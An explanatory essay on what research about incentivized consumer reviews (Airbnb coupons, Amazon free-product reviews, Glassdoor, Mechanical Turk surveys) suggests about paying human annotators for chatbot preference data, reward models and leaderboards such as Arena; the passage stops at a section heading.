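# What incentivized consumer reviews reveal about paying human raters for preference data

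## What paid reviews and paid preference labels have in common

Shops, marketplaces and manufacturers often offer customers money, coupons, discounts or free products in return for reviews. Reviews written for such rewards are called incentivized, and reviews written for nothing are called organic. AI developers also pay people to read two chatbot answers and say which is better. They use these judgments to train the chatbot or to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. Economists and marketing researchers have spent years measuring how rewards affect reviews, but much less is public about paid judgments of chatbot answers. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert describes collecting these judgments as one of the most opaque parts of the training process.

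Here is a transaction of each kind. Between 2014 and 2016 Airbnb, the marketplace for short stays in other people's homes, emailed some guests who had still not reviewed their stay eight or nine days after checkout. The email offered a $25 coupon for a review. A guest who accepted gave the place one to five stars, wrote some text, and got a coupon that was good for a year on any stay costing at least $75. The offer was part of a randomized experiment, which Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*

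*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes how annotators, people paid to label or rate model outputs, compare chatbot answers. An annotator sees a user's request and answers from two different language models. She may check facts with a search engine but may not consult a chatbot. She picks one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks both answers invalid, and adds a sentence or two of justification. Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data, pays her at a rate that depends on the project, her expertise and the local cost of living.

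In both cases someone pays a person for an opinion and then treats the opinion as information about the thing judged. ("Rater" will cover reviewers and annotators together.)

### From verdicts to a reward model

Preference data records which of two or more model answers a person judged better. To produce it, a developer first needs prompts. NVIDIA drew its prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had annotators start with prepared prompts and then write their own. Next, one or more models generate the competing answers. NVIDIA used 17 models. A laboratory training its own chatbot prefers answers from a recent version of that chatbot because, as Lambert explains, models differ in their habits, and judgments about one model's answers are less useful for correcting another's.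 People then compare the answers. NVIDIA collected three to five independent verdicts on each pair and kept the three that agreed best. It discarded pairs for which even those three differed widely, and averaged the three verdicts for each of the remaining 40,476 pairs.

Developers collect preference labels because many qualities, such as how engaging a story is, can't be checked by a program the way a sum or a piece of code can. People can usually say which of two stories they like better, even if they couldn't write either one.

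The comparisons then go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer people would prefer. It gives each answer a single number, its reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) still treats as a necessary foundation:

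P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The formula uses only the gap between them, which is 1, and gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 people should choose A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result. In training, the developer starts with the choices and adjusts the reward model to make them as probable as possible, so a pair on which 73 of 100 annotators chose A pushes the gap towards 1. In practice no pair gets 100 verdicts, so the model has to combine information from a few verdicts on each of many thousands of pairs.

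Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these numbers to train the chatbot. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, meaning those people are predicted to prefer. A variant called direct preference optimization trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods normally treat each label as the annotator's true preference. If the pay scheme nudged annotators towards longer or more flattering answers, the chatbot learns to give such answers.

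The same comparisons can also be used only to test models. Arena, a public website, shows visitors two models' answers side by side and ranks models by the votes. It also runs such tests for companies, a business that reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three unpaid volunteers compared 150 pairs of answers, one from a model before training and one from the model after it, without being told which was which. Because the volunteers were unpaid, their labels are a rare counterpart to organic reviews. A distorted label in a test misleads the people deciding whether to release the chatbot, rather than changing the chatbot itself.

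### The chain from laboratory to rater

Airbnb wrote to its guests and gave them coupons directly, so it was the commissioner, the party that selects and pays the rater. Preference data usually involves more parties. A laboratory buys it from a data vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and pays annotators, and a quality reviewer checks their work. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor negotiate detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers data weekly, typically for about six weeks on a contract of around $500,000. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

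The chain can be hard for annotators to see. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a laid-off writer under the pseudonym Katya. A recruiter's advertisement led her to the vendor Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers called the buyer "the client" and never named it. Finished tasks went to other workers for review. The project stopped two days after she started and never resumed.

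Her first assignment also shows how the work has changed. Vendors now sell a good deal of expert writing and criteria-setting alongside simple comparisons, because chatbots trained on ratings alone learned to sound clever but weren't reliable enough. Her next job was closer to rating. She judged recorded conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. OpenAI also relies on people to make such judgments. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, compares them to the thousands of raters who test Google's search results.

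Workers who produce the data may also review its quality. *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, a worker's essay in Reboot, describes a job advertised at $50 an hour in which half the assigned tasks were reviews of other workers' prompts, paid at $25 an hour.

When a laboratory hires annotators through a vendor, the two share the job of commissioning the labels. In Meta's project, the laboratory wrote the instructions, the vendor set the hourly rate, and auditors from both graded the annotators' written explanations. A laboratory worried about the effects of pay may therefore not have set the pay itself.

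### Four things payment can change

Payment can change who rates. Customers choose whether to leave a review, and many never do, so a reward can bring in people who would otherwise have stayed silent. This is a selection effect, in which the results change because different people are answering. Pay can also affect who takes annotation work. Meta's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, while Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median hourly wage of $15 in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Projects with such different rates are unlikely to attract the same people. Other factors also affect who takes part. In Meta's project, annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, 69% of the Indian participants were men, and everyone needed some English because the instructions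 were in English and the vendor's staff audited explanations in English.

Payment can also change what the same person says about the same thing, which is a reporting effect. With reviews, the usual suspicion is leniency, or rating higher than the experience warrants, perhaps out of gratitude for the coupon. An annotator has an employer to please, and Meta warned against this in its instructions: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

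NVIDIA's data offer weak evidence that annotators' ratings depend on which vendor employs them. Annotators working through Scale AI mostly rated one answer clearly better, while those working through Translated tended to rate the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also allow that Translated's prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, making the answers more alike. This second explanation looks incomplete, because NVIDIA took its coding prompts from the same collection and Scale AI's annotators gave strong verdicts on those too. But code tends to either work or not, which could produce strong verdicts whatever the vendor, and Translated's tasks were in other languages. Nobody varied the vendor while holding the task fixed, so the data can't show whether the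 vendor caused the difference.

Labels also depend on how much care annotators take. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest model of this. An annotator judges a share η of the items properly, called her commitment level, and flips a coin on the rest. The model attributes the coin flips to tiredness, missing expertise and the ordinary wish to save effort when no one is checking, not to bad intent. If p is the chance that a careful annotator picks A, the chance that this one does is ηp + (1 − η)/2. For the pair from before, where p was 0.73, an η of 0.8 lowers the share choosing A to about 0.68, and a reward model fitted to those labels would infer a gap of 0.78 where the true gap is 1. With enough labels, the developer will still find out which answer is better. A bias that annotators share is worse, because it can reverse the order and no quantity of labels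 will average it away.

How carefully workers do a task depends on how much time they are paid to spend on it, as well as on the pay rate. More than half of the surveyed American workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Inconsistent labels don't always come from laziness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer preference questions without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the context suggests. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority view of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A commissioner's choice of which labels to trust can therefore change the result a great deal. Higher pay would improve the work of a bored annotator with a firm view but not that of a diligent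 annotator with no view, and it may be hard to tell from their labels which is which.

Finally, paid reviews and paid preference labels differ in how much one person can contribute. Airbnb wanted reviews for listings that had none, and each guest could supply one review of a stay. Annotation is sold by volume. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1.45 for a set of 20 two-way choices, or about seven cents a choice. In Meta's project, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Unless the developer corrects for this, the busiest annotator's preferences count almost ten times as much in the data as the median annotator's. Paying for output can therefore change whose preferences the model learns, even if the developer hires the same people.

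### Where the comparison is weak

Someone who reviews a flat has stayed in it, whereas an annotator is usually judging an answer to a stranger's question and won't have to live with the results if the advice is bad. Letting annotators write their own prompts, as Meta did for part of its data, makes them more like users. It may also make them as susceptible to flattery as users are. Lambert considers it an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers.

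Most reviewers are volunteers, so Airbnb could compare guests who were offered a coupon with guests who got a plain reminder. Most annotators would not do the work without pay, so anyone commissioning preference data rarely has to choose between paying and not paying. They have to decide how much to pay and for what, and an experiment that compares a coupon with no coupon does not answer those questions. Lambert lists the difference between paid and volunteer labels among the field's open questions.

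The judgments differ in form too. A reviewer typically rates one purchase once, on an absolute scale, while an annotator works through dozens or hundreds of items and often only has to say which of two is better. Generosity that adds a star to every rating may cancel out when two items are compared. Fatigue is an obvious risk for an annotator making many comparisons in an afternoon, but it hardly affects someone who writes a single review.

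Finally, the annotator usually gains nothing from a favourable verdict. She has no host to thank, and often she does not know whose model she is judging. In some cases her pay can even depend on the model failing. The worker in Reboot's essay earned nothing for a question that the model answered correctly too quickly. A more common pressure probably comes from the quality reviewer. An annotator who expects a check has a reason to guess what the reviewer would say, and that would push her labels towards the reviewer's taste. No study of coupons could detect this pressure, because nobody grades a guest's review before releasing the coupon.

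Research on reviews therefore suggests hypotheses about annotators. If a coupon changes which customers write reviews, a laboratory has good reason to check whether a higher hourly rate changes who labels its data. But it cannot infer the size or even the direction of that effect from the coupon study.

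## Separating who rates from what they report

Studies of paid reviews disagree about whether payment raises ratings. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* reports that when one platform suddenly began paying for reviews, they became significantly more positive relative to reviews on Amazon. When Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing, the average rating fell. Both results can be right because payment can change both who writes reviews and what they say, and these changes can move the average in opposite directions.

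The direction of the selection effect depends on who wasn't leaving reviews before the reward was offered. If happy customers review unprompted and disappointed ones don't bother, a reward brings in the disappointed and the average rating falls, but if the volunteers are mostly people with a grievance, the average rises. The reporting effect can also go either way, since a coupon may make one customer grateful and another suspicious.

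Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that, with a reward on offer, a share s of the reviews comes from people who would have written one anyway. Call them regulars, and call everyone else newcomers. Then

change in mean rating = s × (change in regulars' mean) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' mean − regulars' old mean)

Any change in the regulars' mean is a reporting effect. The newcomers' term is harder to interpret because they also get a coupon, and nobody knows how they would have rated without it. If half the reviews come from regulars who now rate 0.2 stars higher than before, and half from newcomers who rate 0.2 stars below the old average, the overall mean doesn't change.

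A reward can also change which products people review. On the platform that began to pay, a disproportionate number of the new reviews were for products that already had high ratings. That can raise a site's average even if nobody rates more generously than before.

### The Airbnb coupon

Airbnb randomized its experiment by listing, with 326,602 listings in the control group and 328,266 in the treated group. Each listing had at least one booking and no reviews. Guests who were slow to leave a review got a reminder in both groups, but only the treated group's reminder offered the $25 coupon, so the comparison separates the effect of the money from the effect of the reminder.

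The coupon raised the share of stays with a review from 24.19% to 37.05%, and the mean rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. Figures from Fradkin and Holtz, converted here to reviews per 1,000 stays, show how the extra reviews were distributed across star ratings.

| Rating | Reviews with the reminder only | Extra reviews with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 stars | 4.5 | 3.1 |
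| 3 stars | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| 4 stars | 67.1 | 46.4 |
| 5 stars | 152.1 | 62.8 |

The coupon increased the number of reviews at every rating, but three-star reviews doubled while five-star reviews rose by only 41%. Calculated from the increase at each rating, the added reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, a fifth of a star below the average for the reviews Airbnb would have received anyway.

The calculation assumes that the coupon didn't change the stars that regulars gave or put any of them off reviewing. Fradkin and Holtz make the same assumptions when they estimate what an extra review does for a listing. The experiment can't test the first assumption, because nobody can tell which treated guests would have reviewed without a coupon. It matters because regulars outnumber newcomers by almost two to one. If the coupon made regulars 0.05 stars more generous, the newcomers' mean would have to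 be 4.18. If it made regulars 0.07 stars harsher, newcomers needn't have differed from them at all, though it is hard to see why the offer of $25 from Airbnb would make guests that much harsher about their hosts.

The reviewed stays in Fradkin and Holtz's study fit a selection effect. With the coupon on offer, the average reviewed stay was worth about $34 less, on a base of $639, and was a third of a night shorter. Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign that the coupon appealed most to travellers on a budget. On earlier trips, these guests had given five stars about as often as the control group's reviewers had, so they weren't habitually harsh. The most likely reason for the lower ratings is therefore that the stays were worse, but the evidence for this is thin. Complaints to Airbnb, the only direct sign of a bad stay, were equally common among reviewed stays in both groups, but only about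 1% of stays led to one.

Many bad stays also went unreviewed. Even with a $25 offer, 63% of treated stays got no review, and complaints were more common among the unreviewed stays than the reviewed ones.

Fradkin and Holtz found signs that the reviews bought with the coupon were less frank, despite the lower average rating. They looked at how later guests rated the same listings. Where the first guest had given five stars, the next reviewer's rating averaged 0.02 stars lower in the treated group than in the control group, and where the first guest had given four stars, it averaged 0.03 lower. A given rating therefore went to slightly worse listings in the treated group. The gaps are tiny, but most of the treated group's reviews came from guests who would have reviewed without the coupon. Only about 29% of its five-star reviews were extra ones prompted by the coupon. If those account for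 the whole difference, their listings later scored about 0.07 stars lower than other five-star listings.

So the coupon seems to have brought in guests with worse stays, who then rated those stays more kindly than an unpaid reviewer would have. Carelessness could also explain the ratings. In a blog post about the experiment, Fradkin describes the added reviews as less correlated with quality, as one would expect if guests rushed their reviews to get the coupon. But careless reviewers should also give some undeserved low ratings, so listings they gave two stars should later do better than other two-star listings. In the treated group, two-star listings did slightly worse. This slightly favours leniency over carelessness, but Fradkin and Holtz warn that comparing listings with the same rating can mislead, because the listings may differ in unmeasured ways.

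The extra reviews brought in no extra revenue. Over the next 120 days, the treated listings got about 1% more views and 1% more bookings, but the bookings were shorter. The difference in their total value was $4 on a base of $1,639, well within chance. Over the following year, guests who had stayed at treated listings booked 0.08 fewer nights on Airbnb, on a base of 5.6, which suggests they had been less pleased with their stay. Fradkin and Holtz estimate that the program cost around $250,000.

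The revenue result is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews. Most listings soon got a review anyway, and the median control listing waited only six days longer for its first. Airbnb also showed no star rating until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star. The later guests' ratings are better evidence, and Fradkin and Holtz could study them only because Airbnb kept records of what happened after the first review. If they had looked only at the number of reviews and the average rating, the program would have seemed a success.

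### Forcing everyone to answer

Airbnb had no way to find out what guests who left no review thought. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, avoided this problem by running an experiment that required some participants to give a rating. They recruited 639 employed Americans through Mechanical Turk, paid them $0.20 for a five-minute survey, and asked them to rate their main employer from one to five stars. Some participants could skip the rating and still be paid. The rest would lose their pay if they skipped it, and none of them quit.

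Marinescu and colleagues also randomly varied the reward. One group got nothing extra, one was promised another 5 cents for the review, and one was promised another 15 cents. Three more groups read an appeal to help other people, either in general, by exposing the best employers, or by exposing the worst.

This design separates the two effects. Everyone in the forced groups answered, so if a reward changes their ratings, it has changed what people report. Any gap between forced and voluntary ratings under the same reward comes from who chose to answer.

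With no extra reward, forced ratings averaged 4.02 stars and voluntary ones 3.45. The less happy employees volunteered, whereas on Airbnb the happier guests reviewed without a coupon. The true gap is probably smaller than 0.57 stars. Two-thirds of the people who had a choice agreed to review, so for selection alone to produce the gap, the third who declined would have had to average about 5.2 stars, which is impossible on a five-star scale. Some of the gap must be due to chance, or having a choice must change how people rate.

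Promising people 15 cents raised the share willing to review from 67% to 84%, while promising 5 cents made no difference. Forced ratings barely changed with either amount, moving by 0.00 and 0.02 stars. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that a large enough reward reduces selection bias, and they find no sign that money distorts what people say. The evidence on selection is weak, because volunteers promised 15 cents still rated their employers 0.29 stars below the forced group. With about 50 people in each group, that difference is not statistically significant, but it could easily be real.

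The finding of no reporting effect is also uncertain, because the margin of error on the 15-cent estimate is about 0.35 stars in either direction, five times the drop in Airbnb's average rating. The money also came from the researchers rather than the employer, so participants had no particular reason to be grateful to the company they were rating.

The general appeal to help others raised the share willing to review to 82%, about as much as the 15 cents did. It also lowered forced ratings by 0.33 stars. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that people who think they are giving advice may worry about painting too rosy a picture. But the appeal also drew in employees who were more contented, which raised the voluntary average by 0.38 stars relative to the forced one. The two effects almost cancelled, leaving the volunteers' average within 0.05 stars of the plain forced group's. Anyone who saw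 only that average would have concluded that the appeal had not changed people's answers. Both estimates are only marginally significant, so this result is better taken as an illustration of how the effects can cancel than as proof that such appeals make people harsher.

Marinescu and colleagues also studied 188,623 reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. After viewing three items, a visitor has to contribute something before seeing more. Reviews written under this rule were more moderate than spontaneous ones, which were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. The spontaneous reviews were only 0.035 stars higher on average, but that was enough to change how industries ranked. Consulting scored higher than advertising and marketing in the reviews written to gain access, but lower in the spontaneous ones. The rule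 reduced self-selection but did not eliminate it, because visitors could contribute a salary report instead of a review.

Volunteers on Glassdoor were thus more extreme at both ends, while those on Mechanical Turk were only more negative. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that some employers ask their staff to post praise on Glassdoor, which they can't do in a survey. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, the published version, emphasizes extremity in its abstract and reports that rewards make reviews less extreme in both settings. A commissioner therefore can't assume that the bias of unpaid raters has a fixed direction to correct for, because it depends on what makes people volunteer in that particular place.

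### What a reward does to the wording

Kaitlin Woolley, a marketing researcher at Cornell, heard a conference talk arguing that rewards make reviews less biased because more people write them. She wondered whether rewards might also bias reviews by changing what people write, as she recalls in an interview with El-Shamandi Ahmed and Jeon (2022), *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews*. She and Marissa Sharif, of the Wharton School, tested the idea in seven experiments.

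Their main measure was the balance of positive and negative emotion in the text, which they scored with language-processing software and human judges. According to Fleischman's (2021) summary in *Incentivized product reviews*, people who expected a reward wrote more positively about a range of things, including a video streaming service and a recent fast-food meal, and enjoyed writing the review more. Woolley's explanation is that the pleasure of getting a reward makes the writing more enjoyable, which in turn makes the text more positive.

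Later experiments tested whether pleasure spills over from the reward to the writing. If it does, a looser link between the two should weaken the effect. As predicted, a reward for taking part in an experiment had a smaller effect than a reward for the review itself. In another experiment, people reviewed a popular breakfast cereal, some after reading negative information about its maker. Among those who had read it, the reward no longer made reviews more positive.

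In the last two experiments, Cornell students reviewed their campus dining or their semester. Half knew before writing that they would be paid for the review, and the other half found out only afterwards. A selection effect is unlikely because everyone was paid and only the expectation differed. Woolley told Fleischman that payment made the dining reviews 55% more positive.

That figure refers to the balance of emotional language and can't be converted into stars. A student might give the dining hall four stars with or without payment, but complain less about the queue when paid. Marinescu and colleagues recorded only stars, which could explain why they saw no effect of money, since people's wording may be easier to influence than their overall rating. Airbnb's data don't support Woolley's result, however. Among reviews with the same number of stars, Fradkin and Holtz found no difference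 between the groups in how often the text was positive. Their measure was crude because it only sorted each text into positive or negative, and 94% of the control group's texts counted as positive.

The rewards in Woolley and Sharif's experiments were $0.20 or $1.00. They expect a reward that excites people more to have a larger effect, but they did not systematically compare different amounts, so a commissioner can't conclude from their results whether higher pay produces more positive judgments.

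### Gratitude against resistance

Woolley's account involves mood, while other marketing researchers have studied why customers think a company offers money for reviews. A customer may feel that she owes the company a favour. She may also feel that it is trying to buy her opinion, and become more critical to prove to herself that it hasn't succeeded.

In one experiment, 183 recent Amazon customers imagined finding a card in the package that asked for a review. For half of them, the card also offered a $10 gift card. The offer more than doubled how likely they said they were to write a review, but it changed the rating they expected to give by only 0.04 stars, which could easily be chance. Their answers to other questions suggest that wanting to give something back to the company raised the rating by 0.04 stars, while resistance to its influence lowered it by 0.06.

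A second experiment, with 168 business students in Germany and an imaginary fitness DVD, produced the same pattern with larger effects. Reciprocity raised ratings by 0.09 stars and resistance lowered them by 0.16, again with no clear change overall. Resistance lowered ratings by 0.21 stars among students who imagined being only moderately satisfied with the DVD, compared with 0.10 among those who imagined being very satisfied. Apparently, an offer of money looks more like a bribe when the reviewer has something to complain about.

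Both the reviews and the $10 in these experiments were hypothetical. The evidence for the two separate motives is also weaker than the evidence for the overall result. The researchers assigned the offer at random, but they could only ask people about gratitude and resistance, and people who report feeling grateful may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, the experiments complicate the earlier finding that the appeal to help others seemed harmless because a selection effect masked a reporting effect. Here two reporting effects mask each other, so even a forced condition like the one Marinescu and colleagues used would show no change.

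If an annotator knows whose model she is judging, a wish to please the company and a wish to show independence could both affect her verdicts. Both motives are probably weaker if she doesn't know.

### Unpaid voters and paid panels

Votes on Arena are AI developers' equivalent of organic reviews, since nobody pays the visitors who cast them. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out that Arena's data reflect two decisions, to use the site and then to vote. Someone who reads both answers and leaves without voting is like an Airbnb guest who never leaves a review. Voters do get something in return, because Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote, much as Glassdoor gives access in exchange for a contribution.

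Who votes matters more when users like different answers, and Fradkin and colleagues find that they do. They used 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much users' tastes vary on features such as length, tables and accuracy. They then simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers to each request, and compared it with one that always uses the most popular model. The first service won 54% of the time when it picked by the content of the request, and 65% when it also considered the user's tastes. If each user had to stick with a single model, 53% would be better off with one other than the overall favourite. These are predictions from a statistical model of people's choices, not results from a live test, but they imply that a different group of voters could produce a different leaderboard.

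Recruiting a panel is one way to control who rates. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain at £9 an hour, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and said which was better. The researchers then weighted the results to match the census. They work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that volunteers are unrepresentative.

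Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. If Arena's visitors are mostly young, as its critics suppose, its leaderboard would place that model higher than the general public would.

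The volunteers and the paid panel agree on the top model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average appeal of the ten models that Fradkin and colleagues compared using Arena votes, and it also ranked first of 28 in Petrova's panel. Who votes may not matter much when one model is clearly ahead.

The remaining differences between Arena and the panel can't be attributed to pay alone, because too much else differed. Petrova's participants called the overall contest a tie about 10% of the time. Arena's visitors declared a tie in 17% of the comparisons that Fradkin and colleagues used, and rejected both answers in another 15%. Perhaps paid raters feel they ought to give a definite answer. But the panel had no button for rejecting both answers, and its members had to talk to the models for longer before judging. Isolating the effect of pay would require giving paid and unpaid raters the same answers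 to judge and the same buttons.

A paid panel is self-selected too. Weighting can correct for too few people over 55, but it can't make the over-55s who take online studies for £9 an hour resemble those who never would. Petrova and colleagues corrected only for age, ethnicity and politics, and they list education and income among the factors further work should add.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of who rates. It uses sortition, which is choosing a panel by lottery so that it resembles the population. The judgments came from PRISM, an existing dataset that records raters' demographics. Models trained on a representative panel's judgments ranked above those trained on the whole pool's, under each of five ranking methods. Since the raters had already answered, the difference must come from whose answers went into training.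 Few developers could repeat this, because preference datasets rarely record who the annotators were.

A representative panel is the wrong aim for some tasks. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers grounded in scientific literature, began with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. It then opened to the public, with checks for anomalous voters. The two phases draw on very different people, so a change in the rankings between them could be due to the voters as easily as the models.

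Unpaid voters can also have a stake in the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites research that found voters can inflate the Arena ranking of a model they want to win. The paper adds that Arena tells companies when testing of their models begins and under what aliases, which may make manipulation easier. A hired annotator who doesn't know whose model she is judging has less opportunity to manipulate the rankings.

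### The same voter, a year later

Another problem with using unpaid votes as a baseline for paid ones is that the volunteers' standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. Rejections rose for all fourteen pairs that came up often in both years.

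The rise in rejections could have been a selection effect, caused by newer and more sceptical voters joining the crowd. Chen and colleagues tested for this by following individual voters, identified by network address. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though only 1,292 voters qualified for this comparison. Network addresses identify people imperfectly, because several people can share one. Even so, the trend should have disappeared in these comparisons if a changing crowd fully explained it.

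Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later. Chen and colleagues think both groups had grown used to better chatbots. They model each voter as having a minimum standard and rejecting both answers if neither meets it. As chatbots improve, the standard rises, so an old chatbot falls short more often even though it hasn't changed. The trend persisted when they accounted for the type of question and for changes to the site.

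This drift could easily be mistaken for a reporting effect, although no payment was involved. If a laboratory compares volunteer votes from 2023 with paid labels from 2024 on the same models and finds the paid annotators harsher, it might attribute the difference to pay, even though volunteers would have become harsher too. Collecting both kinds of label in the same month avoids the problem. If that is impossible, the laboratory can include some unchanged pairs in every batch and subtract any drift in their ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19.

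Choices between the two answers remained much more reliable. During 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

### What hiring raters removes

Hired raters have little choice about whether to rate a particular item. Airbnb guests chose whether to review each stay, and most stays went unreviewed. Annotators rate whatever appears in their queue and may lose pay if they refuse, much like the people whom Marinescu and colleagues forced to review. A model that gives forgettable answers therefore gets as many ratings as one that delights or infuriates people.

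This holds only if annotators can't skip tasks freely. If a project pays by the task and allows skipping, annotators have a reason to skip the long and difficult tasks, and the missing labels are then no more random than Airbnb's missing reviews. A commissioner can check for this by recording which tasks annotators skip and comparing them with the ones they finish.

Hired raters still choose whether to take the job. Even the forced reviews on Mechanical Turk came from people who had accepted a five-minute task for $0.20. Marinescu and colleagues treat those reviews as the best available approximation of the true distribution of opinion, but the reviews can represent only the kind of people who take such tasks. Raising the pay or asking for a degree changes who applies, and assigning tasks carefully afterwards cannot undo that.

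Reporting effects also remain, and they are harder to detect than in reviews because an ordinary labelling project has no unpaid group. If pay makes all the annotators a little kinder or more decisive, the labels alone won't reveal it, so detecting the effect requires varying pay at random. Woolley and Sharif's results suggest a hypothesis to test this way, that payment per verdict has a larger effect than an hourly wage because a reward may influence judgments more when it is closely tied to the act of judging. That is a guess based on reviews of cereal and fast food, and the effect on a choice between two answers could be small.

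Money may not be the strongest influence on ratings. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, a 15-cent payment did not change forced ratings, while a free appeal to help others seems to have lowered them by a third of a star. Annotators are often told why their work matters. A laboratory that tells them their labels will protect vulnerable users may get more cautious verdicts than one that pays the same rate but calls the task product testing.

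## Deciding who pays the rater and what the payment depends on

Airbnb paid for its coupons itself and had little reason to care how any one host scored. Its average rating fell slightly. On Amazon, until October 2016, sellers could give reviewers a product free or at a discount, as long as the review disclosed this. Those sellers cared a great deal about the rating and also picked the reviewers.

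### Sellers who picked their own reviewers

For *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, Park, Shin and Xie (2023) collected 654,463 Amazon reviews of 5,273 products in September 2016, just before Amazon changed its policy. They counted 241,831 as incentivized because the text contained a disclosure such as "received this product for free". They compared these with 310,580 verified reviews, which Amazon had marked as coming from people who bought the product on its site. The incentivized reviews averaged 4.73 stars and the verified ones 4.08. Only 0.5% of incentivized reviews gave one star, compared with about 11% of verified reviews.

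Some of that gap could arise because sellers gave away different products from the ones people usually bought. When Park and colleagues compared reviews of the same product, and controlled for the review's timing and the reviewer's rank and experience, the incentivized reviews were still 0.48 stars higher.

That figure mixes a selection effect with a reporting effect, because 98% of the reviewers in the data had written only one review. To separate the two, Park and colleagues compared reviews by the same people, using 620 of Amazon's top-ranked reviewers who had written reviews both with and without a reward. The same reviewer gave 0.17 stars more when rewarded. If ordinary reviewers behaved the same way, about a third of the 0.48 stars would be a reporting effect and the rest would come from who was reviewing. This split is rough because top-ranked reviewers may care more about their reputations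 than others do, and each rated different products with and without a reward.

Airbnb guests decided for themselves whether to take the coupon, but active reviewers told Park and colleagues that sellers approached people whose earlier incentivized reviews had been positive and informative. A reviewer who wanted more free products therefore had a reason to be generous. According to the University of Florida's *Incentivized online reviews inflate product ratings, sales, even when disclosed*, some reviewers were semi-professionals protecting their future earnings. But some of the reviewers Park talked to believed they were giving honest opinions, even though they consistently gave five stars.

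They may have been right, since a seller who invites reviewers back based on their past ratings can get higher ratings without anyone lying. Suppose half of all reviewers are easily pleased and honestly give five stars to 90% of products, and the other half give five stars to 50%. In the first batch, 70% of reviews are five-star. If the seller then invites back only those who gave five stars, the easily pleased make up 64% of the next batch. After three rounds they make up 85%, and 84% of the reviews are five-star, though no reviewer's standards have changed. A data vendor that keeps the annotators whose labels its client likes could produce the same drift.

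Disclosure didn't prevent the inflation. Park and colleagues offer two possible reasons from research on conflicts of interest. A reviewer who has disclosed the gift may feel less guilty about being generous, or she may add a star because she expects readers to subtract one.

### What happened when the reviews disappeared

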